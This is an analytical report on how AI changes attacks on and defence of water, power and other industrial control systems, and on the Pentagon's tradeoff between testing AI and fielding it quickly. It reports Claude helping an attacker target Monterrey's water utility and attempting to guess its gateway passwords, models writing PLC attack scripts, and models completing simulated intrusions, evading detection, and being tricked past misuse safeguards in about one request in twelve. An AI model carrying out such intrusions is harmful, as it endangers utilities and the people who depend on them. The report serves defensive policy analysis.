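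AI can supply some of this missing knowledge. In early 2026 an attacker looking for data to steal from the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, used Claude for much of the technical work. Claude identified the utility's industrial gateway as a valuable target. The attacker then told Claude to break in, and Claude tried to guess the passwords but failed because they were reasonably strong. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway.

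| Stage | What the attacker needs | What AI makes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | An exposed device, a weak password or a software flaw | Writing and adapting attack code; exposed devices were already easy to find |
| Movement towards OT | A route from the office network to the control network | Much of the work, at least on weakly defended test networks |
| Knowledge of the process | Which equipment matters and what would damage it | Reading manuals and recognising equipment, though not learning how one plant differs from the manual |
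| Physical effect | Harmful commands that the safety system does not stop | Little, on the public evidence from outside laboratories |

### Tests against simulated plants and networks

*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos, a company that sells OT security, ran nearly 17,000 tests on 10 AI models in October. In 2,520 of these tests, researchers gave a model an objective and information about a possible target, and the model had to construct a complete attack plan.

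Three of the 10 models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others, which Frenos also considered frontier models, succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The strongest foreign open-weight model reached 36.2% and the strongest American one 5.2%. Since a model that anyone can download did better than some frontier models, restricting access to frontier models would not keep this skill from attackers.

But the models only wrote plans, and a plan can fail when an attacker can't crack a password or a valve does not respond as expected. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can repeat the test. It also used fairly simple software to guide them, and its co-founder thinks a better set-up would have raised the scores.

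The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can carry out a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial site called Cooling Tower. According to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the most recent models in February 2026 completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got past the third. In April, Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warns against taking comfort from this, because the model got stuck in the office part of the network and its ability to attack the industrial part was not properly tested.

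AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model then completed Cooling Tower in three of 10 attempts. With only 10 attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. The network was small and undefended, and the model started with access to it. Even so, within a few months models went from failing at the second or third step to finishing the attack.

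In October the contractor Booz Allen reported a test of AI models on real equipment in an isolated laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models got from the edge of the network to the control network in just over 16 minutes. Because the models never failed, the test cannot show how much more security it would take to stop them.

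AISI's hardest test is Zero Energy, which despite its name simulates a research company and contains no plant. Its designers protected it much better than the earlier networks, adding a dedicated workstation for administrators and automatic defences on each computer, and they did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

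*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 for the attack. The models devised new techniques as they went, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and one of Windows' main protections for passwords. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and no person or AI was responding to the attack.

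The absence of responders matters a great deal. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, the model succeeded in every simulated network attack but averaged only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as its predecessor. It had no success against fully hardened targets. A utility with people watching its network should therefore fare better than Zero Energy did, if they can tell real alarms from false ones, but many utilities have nobody watching.

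### What AI did in the attacks of 2026

Attackers were already getting into American plants without AI-written code. Since at least March, a group that federal agencies believe is linked to Iran has been accessing controllers at water, energy and government sites. Help Net Security reports that the group used the manufacturers' own configuration software, and the exposed controllers accepted the connection.

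In July, attackers hit 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*. In some American towns they altered the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, without affecting the wider power supply.

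On 19 August 2026, five American agencies warned that unidentified attackers were targeting Siemens S7 controllers in energy, water, food and agriculture, manufacturing, chemicals and commercial buildings (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*). The attackers used AI to write and quickly revise scripts that could read and change a controller's memory, and disguised the scripts as monitoring tools. The agencies think using AI this way greatly reduces the time and expertise needed to attack industrial equipment.

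The attackers looked for controllers that were reachable from the internet and ran outdated software or had default passwords, weaknesses that the AI did not create. The agencies judged that the attackers were mostly exploring these systems and preparing to disrupt them later, and did not attribute any outage or damage to the AI-written scripts.

| Target | What AI did | What weak security allowed | Known effect |
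|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens controllers in the United States | Wrote and revised attack scripts | Access over the internet, through old software and default passwords | Exploration and preparation |
| Monterrey's water utility | Wrote tools and identified the industrial gateway | Access to the office network | None on the plant |
| American water systems, summer 2026 | Not publicly established | Access to exposed controllers | Altered pressure and boil-water notices in some towns |
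| Israeli food producer | None reported | Manual control of valves | Destroyed compressors |

In these four cases, the attacks in which AI clearly helped did the least physical damage. Four cases are too few to show a pattern, and preparation that investigators see in August may lead to damage later. But the cases do show that counting "AI-assisted attacks" is a poor way to measure how much harm AI has added.

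### What defenders have gained

The clearest progress is in finding and repairing flaws in software. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to do both without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in open-source programs of the kind infrastructure relies on. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced 11 patches for such flaws.

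AISI let several AI models attack its own live systems, and they found critical flaws that its staff had missed and have now fixed. Few water utilities could run such an exercise on a live plant, because even a failed attack can disrupt a controller that is sensitive to unexpected network traffic.

A proof can rule out a whole class of software flaws, while a search for bugs may always have missed some. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after patching bugs it found. Such work used to be extremely slow. Proving seL4, a small operating system core, correct took 20 person-years.

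Each proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. The proof for one library shows that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. That proof would not stop an attacker who logs in with a default password. The controllers already in plants also run old, mostly closed-source code that only the manufacturer can change.

AI can also make it worthwhile to protect rare equipment. A security executive told Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, that there may be only 12 copies of a system in the world, too few for anyone to build a defensive product for it. An AI agent could write such a product cheaply. Attackers benefit too, since they can now study a rare controller even if they will never encounter another one. The executive estimated that they would need $3 and three minutes,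 far less than the one well-documented case required.

Restricting the strongest models to defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026, gives the defenders only a short head start. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that by early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company in two of 10 runs, compared with three of 10 for Mythos. Chinese models are catching up too. In Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index*, the best Chinese score for carrying out attacks rose from 47 to 70 in one update, while the best American score was 86.

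Safeguards on public models may slow some attackers. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could be tricked into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed to refuse about one request in 12, although OpenAI also watches for suspicious accounts. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI note that the launch of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. That counts against the most alarming predictions, but attackers may need months to turn a new model into a campaign against plants.

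### Why repairs take longer than attacks

A plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install a patch, so a flaw that attackers learn to exploit in a day can stay open for months. AI can speed up writing the patch and some of the testing, but a water plant may still have to delay installing it because the town needs a continuous supply.

In November 2021 researchers disclosed CVE-2021-31886, a flaw in software that many industrial controllers use, including some made by the German company WAGO. In 2026 researchers at Forescout, a security company that already had an attack that worked on one WAGO model, used Claude to adapt it to another model that the original warning had also listed as vulnerable. This took eight hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in AI usage, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*.

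The table adds an invented plant that first hears of the flaw from this research and has its next shutdown six months later.

| Date | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2021 | Researchers disclose the flaw | 0 |
| 2 September 2026 | The press reports that AI has adapted the attack in under nine hours | 1,758 |
| 3 March 2027 | The plant installs a patch during its shutdown | 1,940 |

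The plant's six-month wait is about 500 times as long as the AI-assisted work. But Forescout's experts started with a working attack and a physical controller, and they had to guide Claude around dead ends and false leads. Paganini (2026) adds in *$536 and 8 Hours* that later AI-written code accidentally destroyed the controller. A criminal without the experts' skills would have needed longer, and might have needed several controllers.

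AI changes the exposure of some plants much more than others. Suppose that once a flaw became public, adapting an attack used to take an expert 60 days and now takes one day.

| When the plant repairs the flaw | Days exposed before | Days exposed now |
|---|---|---|
| After 14 days | 0 | 13 |
| After 182 days | 122 | 181 |
| After 1,940 days | 1,880 | 1,939 |

AI helps attackers exploit flaws sooner, so a plant that patches within two weeks no longer finishes before an attack exists. A plant that neglects a flaw for five years was already exposed for almost all of that time. AI therefore weakens the position of careful operators most.

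Making attacks even faster would add less than a day to any of these figures, so exposure now depends almost entirely on how soon the operator acts. Besides patching, an operator can often cut a controller off from the internet by changing a firewall, without stopping a pump, and the agencies recommend doing both. Disconnecting the controller can break a contractor's remote access and does not help against an intruder who is already inside, but it can reduce a wait of months to a day.

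### Small utilities

Someone still has to know that the controller is on the internet and how to change the firewall, and a small waterworks may have nobody who does. The agencies warn that owners who leave their controllers to outside contractors may not realise that the devices are exposed.

About 45,000 American water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, according to *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026). Around 80% of all American water systems lack basic cyber hygiene, such as sound passwords. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to require better cybersecurity in 2023, but withdrew its policy after industry opposition and legal challenges. Many small systems also fall outside the risk assessments that the agency can still require.

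Two senators have proposed spending $600 million a year on the problem. Divided equally among the roughly 50,000 systems, that is about $12,000 each, enough for equipment and a few visits from a specialist but not for an employee. The money would go further if it funded regional teams that each looked after many towns. Texas has started a pilot programme along these lines, in which security companies find and address weaknesses at no cost to the utility.

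AI could help such teams by checking hundreds of networks for exposed equipment and drafting the repairs. It is much less useful to a town that receives a list of 200 flaws and has one operator, who also fixes the pumps, because finding flaws faster mainly makes the list longer.

### Do basic measures matter more than AI?

Many specialists think utilities should worry less about AI and more about passwords, updates and exposed devices. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official, told Alspach that AI mainly increases the volume and pace of "run-of-the-mill attacks". The evidence from 2026 largely supports this view. In Monterrey, ordinary password security stopped an attacker with a capable AI model, and the attackers in the Siemens campaign looked for neglected controllers.

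One reply is that most small water systems have not followed years-old advice about basic measures. An executive at a security company told Sabin that defenders who depend on yearly budgets and slow legislation will always trail attackers. This is an argument about money and staff, and buying an AI product would answer it only if the product did the work of the missing staff.

Zero Energy offers a more serious objection. Its designers had taken the basic measures and many others, yet two models still got in every time. Utilities with strong passwords and updated software may therefore not be safe for long from an attacker who has such a model without its safeguards. They would also need to watch their networks and respond within hours, and may well need AI to do so. For now, though, an attacker has little reason to spend 15 hours breaking into a well-run utility when they can connect to an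 exposed one in minutes.

The two approaches are compatible, but both take money and attention. If a small waterworks has $12,000, it should first take its controllers off the internet, change the passwords and practise running the plant by hand. A large power company has mostly done these things already, and probably gains more from AI that searches its software and network for problems its staff have missed.

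### The balance by sector and over time

No published data measure the balance directly, so the table gives a judgement based on the tests and attacks so far.

| Sector | Next two years | Ten years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small water utilities | Attackers gain more | Depends on whether anyone funds shared security teams |
| Large power companies | Roughly even, since they have staff and mandatory standards but repair slowly | Defenders could gain more as they replace old equipment |
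| Food plants and other factories | Attackers gain more wherever controllers are online | Depends on how far owners separate machinery from office networks |
| Makers of software and controllers | Defenders gain more, because they can fix products before selling them | Defenders gain more if proofs become routine |

The near-term judgement rests on AI models' cyber abilities improving faster than operators replace plant equipment. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year, and the next models exceeded that trend. If operators replace equipment evenly over 15 years, only a third will be new after five, so even perfect new controllers would protect a minority of plants by 2031.

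This supports getting AI quickly to software makers and to teams that look for exposed equipment. The argument does not apply to AI that controls the pumps, because that AI would be one more system for the utility to protect.

Better data could change these judgements. Regular scans could show how many controllers in each sector are reachable from the internet, and regulators could record how long each plant takes to make a repair after a warning. After an attack, investigators could work with AI companies to find out which stages a model carried out, and publish the result even if it carried out none.

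AISI or a similar body could also run a fair experiment by taking an industrial test site such as Cooling Tower, adding real controllers and a staffed control room, and staging attacks with AI on neither side, on one side and on both. If attackers caused a physical effect less often when both sides had AI than when neither did, AI would be helping the defenders of that kind of plant. The organisers should run the experiment once with a large utility's security team and once with a single operator who has other work to do.

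## How much speed does testing cost?

A staged attack on a staffed control room would take weeks to prepare, and people who want AI in service quickly see those weeks as lost time. Those who want proof first reply that operators will not rely widely on an untested system. Each side can be right about some systems, and a short calculation helps show which side is right about a given one.

### When a test is worth the wait

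A test is worth the delay when

chance of a serious flaw × chance that the test finds it × loss avoided > value lost by waiting.

Suppose a planning tool would give an army 10 units of value a week. Testing it takes eight weeks, so the army loses 80 units by waiting. The tool has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and the test would find the flaw 70% of the time, so the test has a 7% chance of preventing a loss. If the flaw would cause a loss of 2,000 units, the test saves 140 on average and the army should wait. If the loss would be 1,000, the test saves only 70 and the army should field the tool now.

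| Case | Cost of waiting | Chance the test prevents a loss | Testing pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80 | 7% | 1,143 |
| War makes the tool three times as valuable | 240 | 7% | 3,429 |
| A two-week test finds half of serious flaws | 20 | 5% | 400 |
| The tool is an update worth 1 unit a week more than the version in use | 8 | 7% | 114 |

A shorter test can be better than a long test or no test. If the loss would be 2,000 units, the eight-week test gains 60 units after subtracting the harm from waiting, and the two-week test gains 80. Extending the test from two weeks to eight is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed 3,000 units, because the last six weeks reveal few extra flaws.

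Long tests are also less worthwhile when the enemy adapts quickly. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Patt said that a radio in Ukraine lasts only about three months before someone has to reprogram or replace it, because the Russians learn to jam it. An eight-week test would use up over 60% of that time. A flaw would also have less time to do harm. If it would have done 2,000 units of harm spread evenly over two years, only 250 would fall within three months, and a 7% chance of preventing that harm is worth about 18 units. The argument is weaker if the three months start only when the Russians first encounter the radio, because then a test delays the radio's useful life without shortening it. It fails if the enemy finds and exploits the flaw at once.

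The loss is smaller when people can undo the failure. If a planning tool proposes absurd routes, staff will notice, return to the old tool and lose an afternoon. The formula still applies to failures that nobody can undo, such as a strike on a school, but someone has to decide how many units the victims' lives are worth. Starr wanted engineers to leave that kind of judgement to society.

Michael (2026), the Pentagon's research chief, told the same committee in May that the Manhattan Project showed how fast the government could mobilise. Its engineers tested selectively. They tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico because they doubted its complicated design. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full test because its design was simple and the engineers had almost no uranium to spare.

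The calculation's weak point is its inputs. The Pentagon does not appear to publish how often its AI systems have serious flaws or how many of those flaws its tests catch, so two officials who guess differently can reach opposite answers.

### Does testing help people adopt AI?

The Pentagon's official position used to be that trust speeds the adoption of AI by overcoming hesitancy. The Pentagon made this argument in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI, the department's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026.

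If testing makes units more willing to use a tool, a test can be worth the delay even when it finds no faults. Suppose a planning tool would deliver 10 points of value a week if every unit used it. If only half of them would use it untested, it would deliver 5 points a week, or 260 in a year. If 80% would use it after an eight-week test, it would deliver 8 points a week for the remaining 44 weeks, or 352.

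Many staff have taken up AI without waiting for published test results. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* reports that GenAI.mil had over 1.2 million users by April 2026. It also cites a report that staff built more than 100,000 AI agents in the five weeks after a tool for making them became available. Testing probably matters more for adoption where trusting the output could get someone killed. But if staff will use a chat assistant even when it is unreliable, that is a reason to test it, even if testing would not attract more users.

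### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees the realistic tests that the services run, to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of the 126 were filled. The office was back up to 45 posts by September 2025, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

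GAO reported in June 2026 that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Staff who assess individual programmes said they now had more to cover, some in fields they did not know. They thought troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

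The list had shrunk from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. Even so, the number of programmes for each authorised post rose from about two to almost four. (Breaking Defense reports that 90 programmes left a list of 173, but the yearly totals in Defense News fit GAO's summary better.) In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 projects on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual steps. Hegseth's reorganisation also abolished the unit that handled emerging technologies, though it created units for cyber and space.

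Hegseth's stated reason was that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of good systems to troops. He expected to save $300 million a year. The Pentagon gave only technical comments on GAO's draft. GAO found a higher risk of hidden faults reaching troops. It did not confirm a case, but an office with fewer people looking for faults is also less likely to confirm one.

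By this calculation, if the cuts lead overworked staff to approve weak test plans, and the tests then catch 40% of serious flaws instead of 70%, the eight-week test takes just as long but breaks even only at a loss of 2,000 units. Testing would then add little besides delay. Removing duplicate approvals, by contrast, would shorten the wait without reducing what testers find. To learn which happened, one would need to know how long the office's reviews took before and after the cuts, which neither GAO nor the Pentagon appears to have published.

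The Responsible AI programme is also short of staff. In February 2026, it had filled three of its 10 authorised posts, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's October findings, adds that the Pentagon is unlikely to fill the rest while it restructures its AI office. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were incomplete. The Pentagon agreed with GAO that it should give the council a charter and deal with the programme's staffing needs.

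Officials deny that speed has pushed testing aside. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the AI office, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that placing the office under the research chief lets it "move much more quickly". His colleague Robert Malpass praised the office's testers in April for "working tirelessly" on how to evaluate AI agents. The Pentagon also promises rigorous testing of Agent Network, its lead project on AI for battle management. Published test results would be more persuasive than these statements of intent.

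### A faster way to test

GAO reported in December 2025 that major weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. The average was 10 years in 2019, before the Pentagon rewrote its purchasing policy to speed up delivery. An eight-week test would take up just over 1% of a 12-year programme.

If testers join a programme at the start, as GAO wants, the contract can give them access to the maker's digital twin, a computer model of the product. They can then test each version as developers build it and get users' comments on it, instead of running one large test at the end. The Army already has computer models of its vehicle test ranges, which let testers run far more trials than a real range allows and simulate weather conditions not present there that day.

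Some delays are simpler to fix. Officials at the Air Force's test centre told GAO that testers had usually shared their findings only after someone signed the final report, so developers learned of faults later than necessary. Sharing findings the same day would save time with no drawback.

The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Hegseth's purchasing reforms of November 2025 are meant to modernise test facilities and reduce oversight, but they came too late for GAO to assess. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed regional test hubs and a central register of test sites, which could shorten the wait for a test range.

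### The missed demonstrations

Kane and Chaudhry reported that the lead AI projects had missed their July deadline and that the Pentagon had said nothing about their status. Theirs appears to be the only public account of the missed deadline, and some projects had made visible progress. GenAI.mil was already in wide use, and the Pentagon announced Agent Network in June. In March, DefenseScoop (2026) reported plans for a June drone-swarm trial called Crucible, for which the Pentagon later picked 25 companies. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the results.

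The delay is weak evidence against the view that testing is the main obstacle. Over the previous 14 months the Pentagon had cut its test office and set up a board that could waive test requirements, and the projects were apparently still late. The evidence is weak because a first demonstration normally comes before most formal testing, and each project may have had its own problems.

### Testing a model that changes every month

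Software can be updated often and still be tested. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, note that the Navy has updated combat software during a deployment. If a maker replaces its AI model every month, testers can combine several methods that each cover a weakness of the others.

Testers start with a fixed regression set, a set of cases they run on every version to see whether anything has got worse. They should compare the versions case by case. Suppose the old version gets 9,500 of 10,000 cases right and the new one gets 9,550. The new one may have fixed 300 old failures and introduced 250 new ones, which users who have learned where the old version fails will not expect. The developer must not see the cases, or the next version may have learned the answers. Testers also need to add new cases as conditions change.

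A general set of tests cannot cover every job, so each kind of user also needs mission-specific tests. Tests for a targeting cell would include snow, outdated database entries and buildings next to schools, while those for a logistics office would include blocked roads. The people who will use the model should take part. These tests take days because they can go only as fast as the people taking part, including tired officers, whereas a computer can run 10,000 regression cases overnight.

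After that, a limited release gives the new version to a few users while the rest keep the old one. If 5% of Maven's 100,000 users had the new version and each made 10 requests a day, they would make 50,000 in total. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests would occur about five times on the first day, though someone would still have to recognise it.

Recognising it requires monitoring. Staff can track how often users reject the model's output and check a random sample themselves, since users will miss some errors. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that respondents for three of the 10 uses GAO surveyed were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs. Monitoring is a basic precaution, though these 10 uses cannot represent the 378 the Pentagon had reported by February.

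Quickly rolling back to the old version is possible only if that version is still installed, the contract lets the buyer keep it, and someone on duty has the authority to switch. Rollback also works only for faults that people notice. It can replace much of the testing for a chat assistant, but not for targeting software whose errors are discovered months later.

Finally, officials can base the amount of re-approval on how much an update changes the model's behaviour. Regression results are a better measure of this than the developer's description, because a little retraining can alter behaviour on tasks that seem unrelated. An update that changes 1% of the answers, none of them critical, might need one signature, while one that changes 10% would go through the mission tests again. A model that gets a new task or more authority needs a new approval even if its software hasn't changed.

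### Does this fit in 30 days?

Hegseth's 30-day rule leaves room for a schedule like this one.

| Days after public release | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Automated security scans and the regression set |
| 4–12 | Mission-specific tests with users, and attacks by a red team |
| 13–14 | Officials decide whether to begin a limited release |
| 15–28 | About 5% of users get the new version, with close monitoring |
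| 29–30 | Everyone gets it, or the trial users return to the old version |

This is realistic for chat assistants and for tools that schedule repairs, but the Pentagon's security approvals would have to become much faster. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that all three military departments routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software on their networks. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, proposes an automated check within 72 hours for low-risk office tools and a 15-day review for tools such as logistics aids that another service has already certified. Targeting software and autonomous weapons would still need a full assurance case, with no fixed time limit. Courtney also suggests authorising a whole platform, such as GenAI.mil, so that new models on it would not need separate approval.

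Thirty days is too short for targeting software. Nine days of mission tests cannot include a winter, and a limited release would mean using the software in real strikes. In most cases the army loses little by waiting, because its units still have the previous version. As the update in the first table shows, they go without only the new version's improvements. The loss is greater if an enemy has learned to defeat the old version or it has a dangerous security flaw. A targeting cell could reasonably install only every fourth release. The Pentagon could also pay vendors for access before public release, which would give testers several more weeks.

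The rule calls for an arrangement with vendors that "enables" deployment within 30 days, so officials could read it as an order to have each model ready without giving it to every unit.

Staffing may be harder to solve. If each of its eight vendors released a model every two months, the Pentagon would have four new models to test each month. Testing each for 10 kinds of mission would take 40 sets of tests. Kane and Chaudhry say that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation staff or facilities to match the number of vendors.

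### How a utility accepts a change

Before a well-run utility changes its plant, engineers write down what will change and what could go wrong, and someone other than the proposer approves it. The supplier demonstrates the equipment at its factory. The utility's engineers then test it on site, first disconnected from the live process and then connected to it under supervision. They update the instructions, train the operators before start-up and keep a record of the old settings. American safety rules require much of this at plants that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals. The rules exempt like-for-like replacements, but a new version of an AI model should not count as one, even if it has the same name and connections.

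Testing often causes no delay. For example, a plant that cannot install a change until a shutdown in six months has time for an eight-week test. Waiting also costs little when the plant already works. Suppose a pump-scheduling model would save $2,000 of electricity a week. Testing it for eight weeks would mean losing $16,000 in savings. If the test has a 7% chance of preventing a failure, it is worth running when that failure would cost more than about $229,000. Contaminated water or a ruined pumping station could easily cost that much.

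Utilities can also skip most updates. A plant that accepts one version a year has to test only one model in the time the Pentagon would test 12. It still needs a faster route for security fixes and a contract that stops the vendor from changing a cloud model without notice. The utility's method is weaker after start-up, because engineers are used to equipment that stays as they approved it, but a model's accuracy can drift.

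An army could adopt the waterworks' rule that operators train on a change before they use it, but not the same timetable, because an army, unlike a waterworks, faces an enemy who learns to jam its equipment.

### Finding the real bottleneck

A shorter test speeds up a project only if the project is waiting for the test. If lawyers need 12 weeks to settle the data rights while testers do eight weeks of work, cutting the test to two weeks saves no time.

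The available figures suggest that other steps take more time than security authorisation. If the three to six months of authorisation that Courtney describes are part of the 18 months that Stanley said software can need, abolishing it would still leave 12 to 15 months. But the two figures may not describe the same projects, and neither measures the time spent testing whether the software worked.

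Courtney gives several other causes of delay. The Army cannot easily retrain a Navy model if the two services label their data differently. A commercial licence may limit a model to one programme. Testing also causes some unnecessary delay, because each service sets its own standard of evidence. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy would still test it from scratch before using it on ship turbines. Common standards would save that time without weakening the tests.

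Staff and experience may be scarce too. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), GAO found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who worked on AI or which posts needed AI skills. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO urges agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. Some tools may also be less useful than their buyers hoped. In *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, Mitchell (2026) reports that early results have in some cases fallen short of the hype.

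The Pentagon could find out by recording the date on which each AI project finished each step, from the first request to regular use.

| What the records might show | Likely bottleneck |
|---|---|
| Projects wait for a test range or for testers | Testing, and more testers would speed it up |
| Projects with test waivers reach users no sooner than similar ones without | Something other than testing |
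| Models pass their tests, then wait for data or a licence | Data or contracts |
| Units have the tool but few people use it | Training, trust or the tool itself |

The waivers would be especially informative because officials could also compare how many serious faults appeared after fielding in projects with and without them. The projects would need to be similar in difficulty and risk. If the board mostly waived tests for simple office tools, waivers would appear to save time and do no harm, but officials would learn little about the effect of waiving tests for targeting software.
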